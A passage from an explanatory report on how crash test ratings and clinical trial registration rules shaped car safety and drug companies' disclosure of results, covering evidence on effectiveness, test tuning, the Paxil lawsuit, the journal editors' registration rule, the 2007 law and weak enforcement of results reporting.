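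Not every study found a benefit. *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010) analysed 1,259 British cases that closely resembled Euro NCAP's tests and found no significant link between ratings and either death or severe injury. But its margins of error were very wide. For drivers in one lower-rated group, the odds of a serious head injury were between 0.2 and 1.7 times those for drivers in cars with the best head-protection rating. The study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the Swedish one.

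Results for pedestrians are also mixed. *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, by Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer for Germany's road research institute, reviews the European research. It describes another analysis by Pastor, of 7,576 accidents in German towns. A car with 22 points in Euro NCAP's pedestrian test was 35 percent less likely to kill the person it hit than a car with 5 points. Earlier work on cars tested before 2002 had found no significant link in British, French or German records, but it could compare only one-star and two-star cars.

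### Did the ratings cause the improvement?

Cars became safer while the ratings were in force. Between the 1979–82 models and the 1987–91 models, the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on collisions fell by 24 percent, according to Kahane. Over the same period, the share of cars with a poor combined test score fell from 49 percent to 9 percent. Kahane warns that this does not prove the ratings caused the improvement, because the government was also requiring airbags or automatic belts. The timing is some evidence that the ratings helped, since most of the fall had come by the 1983–86 models, before the government began phasing in that requirement with the 1987 models.

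The effect of ratings is harder to isolate in Europe, because the new legal crash tests took effect only a year after Euro NCAP's first results. The European Commission says Euro NCAP has significantly influenced car design "together with key legislative provisions". Cars were also getting heavier, which protects their occupants but endangers the people they hit. National death counts are even weaker evidence, because they also depend on driving speeds, seat belt use and how safe the roads are.

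Comparing two cars in the same crash removes most of those problems, but it cannot show why one maker built a better car. A company with good safety engineers will probably build cars that do well both in tests and on the road, even if nobody publishes the test results.

Since 2012 the IIHS, the insurers' testing organisation, had been running a test that crashed a quarter of the car's width into a wall, on the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough to earn the top rating on the passenger's side too. Some makers had strengthened the side that the institute tested and left the other side weaker.

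The difference between the two sides of these SUVs is strong evidence that ratings change cars, because both sides have the same maker, the same weight and the same laws to satisfy. It is equally strong evidence that the changes can be limited to what the test covers. No manufacturer had cheated, as Volkswagen did in its emissions tests, and protecting the driver first makes some sense because every car on the road has a driver. But a buyer who saw the top rating had no reason to suspect that it applied to only the driver's seat. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

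### Tuning a car to one crash

Critics of NHTSA's frontal test argue more broadly that manufacturers have spent the last twenty years adjusting belts and airbags for a single kind of crash that hardly anyone has.

A car that hits NHTSA's wall at 35 mph bounces back slightly, so its velocity changes by about 39 mph. In American crash records from 1994 to 2015, only 0.33 percent of belted people in frontal crashes, and 8.6 percent of those with severe or fatal injuries, were in crashes with a change of 35 to 40 mph. About half of the severe injuries happened in crashes with a change of less than 26 mph. A stiff front end keeps the passenger compartment intact in a fast crash, but in a slower one it can stop the people inside more abruptly than necessary.

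Test results for small and midsize cars from five manufacturers partly support this argument. The driver's average head injury score fell by 40 percent between models from around 1980 and those from around 1990. By 2020 it was 76 percent below the 1980 level, but the further drop was not statistically significant. Chest deceleration fell by 18 percent in the first decade and hardly changed afterwards. On the road, the share of belted drivers in frontal crashes who suffered serious or fatal injuries was 1.66 percent in models built before 1990 and 1.39 percent in models from 2010 to 2021, a difference within the margin of error.

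Cars got much better at the test but only a little better on the road. Critics argue that this is because gains in fast crashes were cancelled out by losses in slow ones. They calculate that newer cars prevented 9,144 severe injuries in the fast crashes recorded from 1994 to 2015 and added 8,959 in the slower ones. The first figure is well supported, because the risk of severe injury at 35 to 40 mph roughly halved. The second is much weaker, because the older records gave no risk for crashes below 20 mph. The critics assumed that the risk there had risen as much as it had between 20 and 30 mph, and more than half of the 8,959 injuries come from that assumption.

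Swedish research partly answers the critics. Lie and Tingvall looked for signs that highly rated cars did worse in milder crashes and found none, although their method could not cover very gentle ones. Kullgren and colleagues estimated that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 58 percent lower in models launched from 2015 to 2018 than in those launched from 1980 to 1984. *Developments in car crash safety since the 1980s* (2020) also reports steady improvement, based on crashes from 2000 to 2019. These results make it hard to believe that cars in general have stopped getting safer. But they aren't evidence for the American frontal test, because the cars studied were designed for European tests and laws. Critics of the American test do accept that it led to much better car structures and seat belts in its first decade or so.

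Other people think the test is too slow. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Joan Claybrook led after leaving NHTSA, pointed out that fatal frontal crashes were most common at travel speeds of 40 to 60 mph. The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because drivers often brake before impact, and fatal crashes are more violent than those that only injure people. A faster test would address Public Citizen's objection but make the tuning problem worse. Testing several kinds of crash, with dummies representing different people, deals with both objections better than any single speed could.

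### When nearly every car gets five stars

A rating also becomes less useful when almost every product scores well. By 2019 most new cars in America had nearly the same number of stars, which the Consumer Federation of America called "starflation". Buyers could no longer use the stars to tell the best cars from the worst, and a company that already had five stars could not raise its rating by improving. *The Car Book* regraded NHTSA's results on a scale from 1 to 10 to show the differences.

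Finer grades help only if they reflect real differences between cars. When NHTSA crashed fourteen nearly identical Chevrolet Citations in the early 1980s, the driver dummies' head-injury scores typically varied by about a quarter of the average. That much variation doesn't matter when one car scores 600 and another 2,000, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two cars that both do well. Once most models do well, a programme needs a harder or different test.

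Star ratings are inflated in Europe too. Of the 437 models that Euro NCAP rated from 2009 to 2019, Bäumer and colleagues count 305 with five stars and 75 with four, or 87 percent in total. But the stars became harder to earn. For example, Euro NCAP added a full-width frontal crash in 2015 and, in 2020, a test of how occupants fare when the car is hit on the side opposite them. The average rating was 4.82 stars in 2009 and 4.65 in 2019. Bäumer and colleagues think that safer cars and stricter tests roughly offset each other.

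Five stars in 2019 meant a better car than five stars in 2009. Most makers kept up with the tougher requirements, partly because Euro NCAP announces them years in advance. Buyers can compare five-star cars using the percentage scores that Euro NCAP publishes for each part of the assessment.

Euro NCAP introduced another rating scheme in 2026 and plans to revise it every three years. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes its four parts, which are safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. The crash tests now cover more kinds of collision and more variation in people's age and build, so a car tuned to protect an average man in one kind of crash should be less likely to earn top marks.

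The American programme has moved much more slowly. In 2019 the Consumer Federation of America called it "stalled in neutral" and complained that NHTSA was testing cars in essentially the same way as forty years earlier. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add four driver-assistance technologies to the programme, including automatic braking for pedestrians, and adopted the ten-year plan for further changes that Congress had demanded in 2021. In 2025 it postponed the additions from 2026 to 2027 models.

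Much of the difference comes from how the two programmes make decisions. Euro NCAP's members can agree on a harder test and set a date for it. NHTSA usually consults first, which gives manufacturers more chances to delay. A rating therefore needs a standing procedure for making the test harder, with dates fixed in advance and someone other than the makers in charge. Three years between revisions is reasonable for cars, which take years to design, but a test can become too easy for AI models in months. Regular revision also makes old and new ratings no longer comparable, so someone choosing between a used car from 2012 and one from 2020 needs to know the year of the test as well as the number of stars.

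## How were drug companies brought to register their trials?

In 1997 Congress required drug companies to register many of their trials, but they did not begin to register them in large numbers until 2005. A lawsuit in 2004 turned unpublished results into a public scandal, and the leading medical journals then said they would not consider reports of unregistered trials. Congress passed a stronger law in 2007.

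Reformers started with a harder problem than the crash testers, who could buy the cars. A company that runs a drug trial has the only copy of the data, and outsiders may not know the trial took place.

### A law without a penalty

*Section 113 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, 2002) contains the original law and official guidance on it. Congress wanted to help people with serious or life-threatening diseases find trials they could join, so it required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to submit the purpose of the drug, who could take part, where the trial was running and whom to contact. Sponsors had to send this information within 21 days of opening a trial to patients.

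Section 113 did not require sponsors to state what outcome a trial would measure, and publishing results was voluntary. A sponsor could also keep a trial off the list by certifying that publicity would substantially interfere with recruitment, unless the government disagreed in writing. The section set no penalty for sponsors who did not comply.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, opened the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in February 2000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, later wrote to about 3,000 sponsors to find out which of their studies belonged in the registry. By June 2004, 246 companies had listed only about 1,200 trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Listings and Results Go Public* (2004).

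The FDA had also checked the cancer trials submitted to its drug division during nine months of 2002. Companies sponsored 127 that met the criteria for listing, and 48 percent of those were on the registry, compared with 91 percent of eligible NIH trials. The NIH had a head start because ClinicalTrials.gov had absorbed its databases of cancer and AIDS trials. Companies listed a relatively high share of their cancer trials. *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication*, a briefing for Congress by Williams and Thaul (2004), cites a newspaper report that the listing rate for some other serious diseases was in single digits. A later FDA report put participation in 2002 at 35 percent, according to Pink Sheet's *ClinicalTrials.Gov Participation Is Up From 2002 Rate Of 35%, FDA Report Says*.

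Critics suggested that the FDA halt unlisted trials or delay approval of the drugs being tested. Neither FDA officials nor patient advocates wanted that, because it could slow research or keep a valuable treatment from the patients the registry was meant to help.

At a hearing on cancer trials in May 2004, Representative Henry Waxman called the companies' failure to take part "inexcusable", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Harnessing Science* (2004). He also regretted that the industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had been unable to send a witness.

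### The Paxil lawsuit

On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over Paxil, its brand of the antidepressant paroxetine. The suit accused the company of "repeated and persistent fraud" (Dyer 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). Spitzer's office said that GSK had conducted at least five studies of Paxil in children and adolescents but released only one (Fox News, *GlaxoSmithKline settles Paxil related suit*). The suit also accused GSK of concealing studies that indicated the drug could lead to suicidal behaviour in children (Kondro 2004, *New standard of disclosure set*). The evidence included a leaked company memo.

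Spitzer argued it as a consumer fraud case, claiming that a company misleads doctors and patients if it tells them only about its favourable trials. He did not rely on the 1997 registration law.

GSK called the charges unfounded. The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that the company had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative and inconclusive results at medical conferences. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of deceiving the regulator, but a weaker one against the charge of keeping results from doctors, who could easily have missed the conferences. The FDA treated much of what companies submitted as proprietary. A 2002 law allowed it to post summaries of paediatric trials, but it had no such power for trials in adults.

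On 18 June GSK announced that it would create an online database, and on 26 August it settled. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* gives the main terms:

- By the end of 2005 GSK had to post summaries of all studies completed since 27 December 2000, around the time of the merger that created the company. It also had to post older studies that were likely to matter to a doctor's judgement.
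- For later studies of drugs already on sale, it had ten months from the end of the study. For new drugs, it had ten months from the first sale.
- It had to advertise the register in seven prominent medical journals, in half-page advertisements placed before the first article.

GSK had to keep the register running for ten years, and Kondro notes that it would also include side effects, mid-trial changes of method and trials that ended early. GSK paid $2.5 million. Spitzer had sought a sum reflecting the company's profits on Paxil for young people with mood disorders, and sales to that group were $55 million in 2002. The payment was therefore probably the easiest part of the deal for GSK to accept.

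GlaxoSmithKline's first batch of results covered 65 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Forest Laboratories, which Spitzer was also investigating, agreed to create a register of results, and Eli Lilly said it would publish the results of all trials of the drugs it sold.

Because GSK settled, no court decided whether withholding the studies was fraud. The order bound only GSK and dealt mainly with trial results. Checking that those results were complete would require a list of trials, with each one recorded when it began.

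### The journals' rule

The editors of the leading medical journals asked for that list. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors then had eleven member journals, including The Lancet, the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. In September 2004 all eleven published the same statement, *Clinical trial registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004). The editors admitted that journals were part of the problem, because journals tend to prefer trials that show a large effect.

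The journal editors said they would consider a report only if the researchers had registered the trial in a public registry. If a trial began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, the researchers had to register it by the time the first patient joined. For trials already under way by that date, they had until 13 September 2005.

The rule covered any study that assigned people to different treatments to find out how a treatment affects health. It included surgery and behavioural treatments as well as drugs, and was not limited to serious diseases. The editors exempted phase 1 trials, which test early on whether a drug is toxic and how the body handles it. Researchers had to state their hypothesis, their primary and secondary outcomes, how many patients they planned to enrol and who was paying. The registry had to be free, searchable, open to everyone and run by a non-profit organisation, which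 ruled out company websites. The editors knew of only one registry that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

The deadline made the rule effective because a company has to register a trial before it knows the result. Suppose a company plans ten trials and expects four to produce results that it wants to publish in a leading journal. It can't tell in advance which four, so it has to register all ten, and the six that disappoint are already on a public list. If the editors had allowed registration after the trials ended, the company could have registered only the four successes.

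Companies cared about these journals because doctors read and trust them. Spitzer's settlement relied on this too when it required GSK to advertise in them. University researchers also had reason to comply, since their careers depend on publication. The editors could use their penalty because rejecting an article does not keep a drug from patients, although it does leave one more trial unpublished. Accepting late registrations until September reduced that harm for trials that had started before anyone knew of the rule.

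A company that never meant to publish a trial in a journal still had nothing to lose by leaving it unregistered. The editors also could not easily check what companies entered in the registry. Williams and Thaul report that the director of the National Library of Medicine, the part of the NIH that runs ClinicalTrials.gov, worried about trials outside the control of American agencies and asked how his staff would even know "that the trial exists".

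### What the companies wanted instead

On 7 September 2004, the day before the editors' statement appeared, PhRMA announced its own plan for a database of trial results, which would open in October. Members would post summaries of trials completed since October 2002, whether favourable or not. The scheme was voluntary and covered only drugs approved in the United States. It left out exploratory trials and trials that companies had never completed, and it did not address registering trials at the start. PhRMA told legislators that its database would make information available at once, whereas a new law could take years. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, had argued a few weeks earlier that a registry would curb abuses only if it listed every trial from its start and a publicly accountable body ran it.

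Drug companies objected mainly that registering trials would reveal commercial secrets. They had raised this objection even to the 1997 law, which required them to disclose little more than who could join a trial and where. FDA staff replied that market analysts usually knew such facts by the time a drug reached phase 2 or phase 3 trials, which test whether it works. The objection is stronger for early research, where a rival could learn which idea a company is pursuing, and for outcome measures, which can reveal how the company hopes to distinguish its drug from others.

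Companies also feared extra paperwork and delay (Bhatt, 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*). PhRMA spokesman Jeff Trewhitt warned that the result of any single trial could mislead people, since companies usually run a dozen to twenty trials to support a new medicine. He was right that a drug shouldn't be judged by one trial, but that is also a reason to publish all of its trials.

The editors answered that greater public confidence in research would make up for the drawbacks of disclosure. This is not very persuasive for a company acting alone, because it alone would reveal its plans while its rivals shared the benefit. The argument is stronger if all companies have to register at the same time, because each then learns about its competitors' trials too.

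By January 2005, PhRMA and its European, Japanese and international counterparts had agreed in a joint position that companies would register all trials except exploratory ones on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of the start of enrolment. They also promised to publish the results of those trials for any drug on sale, whatever the results were. Companies would verify their own compliance. The National Academies' *Current Registry Activities* says the associations developed this position partly in response to the editors.

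The remaining dispute was mostly over delaying the release of commercially sensitive information. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought editors, researchers, regulators and companies together in April 2005, and they agreed on twenty items that every registered trial should include, such as a unique number and the source of funding. The WHO left open whether sponsors could delay disclosing five of the items: the scientific title, the treatment, the target number of patients, and the primary and secondary outcomes.

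The WHO wanted registries around the world to use the same twenty items so that people could search them together. It could only recommend the list, but journal editors could make companies complete it. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) adopted all twenty items as the journals' requirement and expected researchers to complete them at the start. Their one concession to the industry was to let each editor decide case by case, for the next two years, whether to consider an unregistered exploratory trial.

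### The summer of 2005

The number of studies registered at ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73 percent between 20 May and 11 October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) breaks down the trials that tested a treatment and leaves out studies that only observed patients.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
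|---|---|---|
| NIH and other federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Weekly registrations rose sharply just before and after the editors' deadline of 13 September, which suggests that the deadline prompted companies to register. A Japanese registry also had a peak that month, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, although American law did not apply to most of the trials it listed. Registrations there then fell to fewer than 40 a month for about two and a half years, so much of the peak was probably a backlog of trials already under way.

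Over the summer, companies also registered many trials that the 1997 law did not require them to register. The law applied only to trials under the FDA's rules for investigational drugs. Trials outside those rules made up 4 percent of the industry's trials on the registry in May, but 45 percent of those it added over the summer.

It is harder to tell how much of the industry's increase was due to the editors and how much to the lawsuit. GSK was already under a court order, other companies had reason to fear Spitzer, and the trade associations had promised in January to register more trials. The editors' effect is easier to see at the universities, where registrations rose almost eighteenfold even though neither the Paxil settlement nor the industry's promise applied to them. The threat to refuse papers was therefore powerful on its own, at least for people who run trials mainly to publish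 the results.

Some companies registered their trials without naming the drug. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries gave a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, as did 53 of GSK's 104 and 22 of Pfizer's 75. The editors had complained about this practice that month and warned that they would treat such entries as inadequate. By October, Merck had one vague entry out of 184, but GSK still had 48 out of 232, even though it had settled the Paxil case.

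Companies had most wanted to protect the primary outcome field. The journals required them to complete it, but ClinicalTrials.gov did not. Zarin and colleagues found an entry in 76 percent of the records that industry added over the summer, but large companies differed enormously in how often they completed the field.

| Company | New records that named a primary outcome |
|---|---|
| Pfizer | 221 of 224 |
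| GlaxoSmithKline | 63 of 66 |
| Merck | 9 of 46 |
| Novartis | 8 of 239 |
| Hoffmann–La Roche | 0 of 13 |

Pfizer and GSK had as much to lose to competitors as Novartis did, so it is hard to believe that secrecy made the field impossible to complete. Entries could also be too vague to use. Of 657 entries from the ten largest companies, 31 percent gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause within 30 days. Another 17 percent gave a vague term such as "tolerability", which leaves a company free to choose a favourable measure later. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, told HealthDay that companies needed to complete every field "in a meaningful fashion". Merck replied that it was committed to registering its trials and was pleased to see its progress acknowledged in the research.

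### The 2007 law

The editors could not force companies to register trials that nobody wanted to publish, and their rule did not require anyone to report results. Only a law could require every company to do both. Legislators had been working on one since 2004, and by the Institute of Medicine's 2005 workshop they had introduced 55 bills in 20 states and several in Congress. A single trial often has patients in many states, so different rules in each state would have been a serious nuisance for companies. This gave the industry a reason to prefer one federal law to none.

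Waxman and another congressman, Edward Markey, proposed a bill in June 2005 that would have required companies to register trials and publish their results, and fined those that did not. Congress put similar duties into section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The section covers most controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, except the earliest-stage ones, and the registration requirement is no longer limited to trials for serious diseases. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, slightly later than the journals allow, and state their primary and secondary outcomes.

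The law also requires sponsors to submit summary results and information on side effects to ClinicalTrials.gov, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). These are generally due within 12 months of a trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Posting results no longer depends on whether a journal is interested or a company is willing, although the law allows delays for some products that the FDA has not yet approved.

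Congress also added the penalties that the 1997 law lacked. The FDA can seek fines, which were originally capped at $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day that a sponsor failed to correct a violation after a 30-day notice. Federal agencies can withhold grant money from researchers who do not comply. These penalties fall on the sponsor without delaying a drug, so the FDA no longer has the excuse it had in 2004. But in March 2026, the agency was still writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them that they had to submit results (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

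## Did trial registration end selective publication?

Trial registration did not end selective publication, but unfavourable results now reach the public more often than they did before registration became routine. How much of the improvement came from registration is hard to tell, because lawsuits and growing awareness of the problem also encouraged disclosure. Many companies and universities still miss the American deadline for posting results, and there is no public record of the FDA fining any of them.

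### Antidepressants as filed and as published

Finding unpublished trials requires a list of trials that does not come from the journals. The FDA has one for approved drugs, because a company seeking approval must report all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials to the agency, and the agency publishes its reviews. In 2008, the psychiatric researcher Erick Turner and his colleagues compared these reviews with the journal articles on 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants.

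| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average benefit over placebo, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit over placebo, journal articles | 0.41 | 0.29 |

A trial counts as unsuccessful here if the FDA did not find that the drug clearly beat placebo on the main measure. The benefit is in standard deviations, so 0.31 means the average patient on the drug improved more than the average patient on placebo by about a third of the normal spread between patients. The benefit reported in journals was about a third too high for the older drugs and about a fifth too high for the newer ones.

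Journals reported nearly all the successful trials accurately in both periods. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 23 of the older trials were never published. At least ten unsuccessful ones were published in a form that conflicted with the FDA's verdict. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial of these drugs had succeeded, when about half had.

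Turner and colleagues list registry numbers for eight of the 15 unsuccessful newer trials, and all eight reached a journal in some form. Of the seven without a number, six remained unpublished, including five trials of the drug vilazodone. This is consistent with the idea that companies find it harder to leave a trial unpublished once it is publicly registered. But the unregistered trials may have been older, and companies willing to register a trial may also be more willing to publish it.

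Two of the eight registered trials were published in a misleading way. Both had tested the drug desvenlafaxine and failed. The manufacturer's researchers combined them in one article and used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. The result would not have been significant with the method used in the FDA's review. The article reported the separate failures on the fifth page of the results but not in the abstract.

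Antidepressants are also an unusual case because they had attracted lawsuits, including the one over Paxil, and much critical research. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but accept that much of it might have happened without them. The newer group included only four drugs, so a policy change at one or two companies could have shifted the figures considerably.

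### The heart trials that stopped succeeding

Registration can also change the results of trials that researchers do publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

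All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them are published whatever the result, so unpublished failures cannot easily explain the difference. They suspect that researchers in the earlier trials chose their main measure after seeing the data.

Choosing the main measure after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose such a drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If researchers take ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks like a success is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who have named their main measure in a public registry cannot quietly replace it with whichever one worked. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment showed a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than the main one.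 If the researchers had been free to lead with those results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. The institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. The trials also measured different things. Many early trials measured blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of people who fall ill or die. Sorting Kaplan and Irvin's list by what each trial measured gives a rough idea of how much the difference in measures matters.

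| Main measure | Benefit found, before 2000 | Benefit found, 2000 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Anything else | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

The fall is just as steep among trials that counted illness or death, so the change of measures does not explain it. A switch to tougher comparisons does not explain it either, since about 60 percent of the trials in each period compared the treatment with a placebo.

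The timing of registration is a more serious difficulty. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had begun to receive funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers must have registered many of them partway through, perhaps years after choosing the main measure. Late registration still stops anyone from changing the measure at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than the journals later demanded. The result of 2 in 25 may also have been partly bad luck. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials across medicine, 33 of which found a significant benefit on the main measure.

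Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown that registration caused the fall. It is the most plausible of the explanations they consider, and the best evidence for it is the 12 trials with a benefit on some other measure. Nobody knows how much of the fall it accounts for.

### Outcome switching

Researchers can still register one measure and report another, which is known as outcome switching. A registry lets readers catch this by comparing the entry with the article, but does not prevent it. There can be good reasons for a change, such as a measure proving impractical, but honest researchers report and explain the change in the article.

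Few readers compare a published article with its registry entry, but discrepancies are common. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) checked phase 3 trials that leading journals had published in 2016 and early 2017. In 74 percent of them, at least one result in the article differed from the registry. That figure covers every kind of discrepancy, probably including some careless mistakes, so it is not a rate of outcome switching.

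The COMPare project at Oxford, led by the doctor and campaigner Ben Goldacre, asked journals for corrections. His team checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the measures the researchers had specified in advance, and judged that 58 had problems that needed a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. Some journals published every letter they received, and others published none.

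Journals have not enforced their registration rule consistently either. Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials registered late or not at all. Editors can quickly confirm that a registration number exists, but comparing an article with its registry entry takes more work and may embarrass an author or the journal.

### How many sponsors post their results

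Exactly which trials the 2007 law covered remained unclear until the government published a regulation in late 2016. The first results under the clarified rules were due in January 2018.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* covers all 4,209 trials that DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results within the one-year limit for 1,722 of them (40.9 percent). Including late submissions, they had reported results for 2,686 (63.8 percent), which left 1,523 trials with no results posted. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

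The deadline had some effect. Submissions rose sharply as it approached, and the typical trial missed it by about two months. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, which the research did not count. The law requires results on the registry as well because journal articles are often incomplete, and for many trials the registry is the only place results appear.

More results are available now. In 2026 the campaign group TranspariMED, in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, cited an independent estimate that 21.5 percent of due results were missing, compared with 36.2 percent in DeVito and colleagues' research. Part of that improvement may reflect the extra years sponsors have had to post results from the older trials. The FDA's own estimate is higher, with no results on the registry for 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law.

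Europe has a similar problem. A European Commission rule also gives sponsors a year to report results. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had complied for 49.5 percent of the trials whose results were due. In *Key Finding*, Pkhakadze (November 2026) put on-time reporting at 48 percent and described new enforcement measures by the European Medicines Agency.

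These percentages include only trials that the rules cover. ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 500,000 studies, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) explains that the American law does not cover most of them, including phase 1 drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments.

### The fines that nobody has paid

The maximum daily fine has risen with inflation to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. DeVito and colleagues calculated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record that it had collected any.

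Before it can fine anyone, the FDA sends a private warning called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. By April 2026 it had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. In July 2026 the agency's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no fines for any of the eight. The eight recipients were small companies, two individual doctors and an Italian foundation. In October 2026 the agency sent notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*.

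The few formal notices seem to have worked. The Italian foundation, FADOI, received one in December 2024, and the FDA later wrote that the foundation appeared to have dealt with the problem. The list shows follow-up letters for all six recipients whose notices date from 2024 or earlier. A sponsor that has received a notice has good reason to believe a fine could follow, but hardly any sponsors receive notices.

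The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance and would focus on the trials that mattered most for public health. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, later petitioned it to impose fines. The agency refused but agreed to make its pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED partly blames the law, because FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

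The mass reminder of March 2026 let the agency avoid that work. The agency searched the registry for trials that probably fell under the law, found over 3,000, and emailed everyone responsible for them. TranspariMED had suggested the idea and expects it to produce hundreds of missing results, as similar reminders have in Europe. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind the petition, worried that it would be "more symbolic than substantive". Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the reminder, has since left the agency, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

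### Companies and universities

Drug companies now comply with disclosure rules better than universities do, even though the companies fought compulsory disclosure and universities mostly did not. DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of posting results on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for the type of trial and the sponsor's experience. For example, if universities posted 30 percent of their results on time, similar companies would post about 57 percent. Trials sponsored by the American government did worst, with 31.4 percent on time.

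Experience made an even bigger difference. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. A large company has staff whose job is to meet regulators' deadlines, and it constantly deals with the FDA over matters far more valuable than a late registry entry. At a university, the job often falls to a researcher who has moved on to another project and gains nothing professionally from posting a disappointing result. TranspariMED thinks this lack of incentive is a bigger problem in universities than deliberate concealment.

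*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data from 2014 to 2017 at seven universities. Researchers had registered 64 percent of the trials in advance and posted results on a registry for 46 percent. Within five years, they had reported results somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81 percent. Most of the trials therefore had public results, but anyone relying on the registry would have missed many of them.

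Universities can leave almost all their trial results off the registry when no law requires them to report. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that were past the usual reporting deadline and had no results there, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021). The American reporting law clearly applied to only four of those trials.

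The companies' record is still far from good. Once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some companies were withholding unfavorable results rather than forgetting a deadline. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to post results was longer than the law allows.

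### Naming the missing trials

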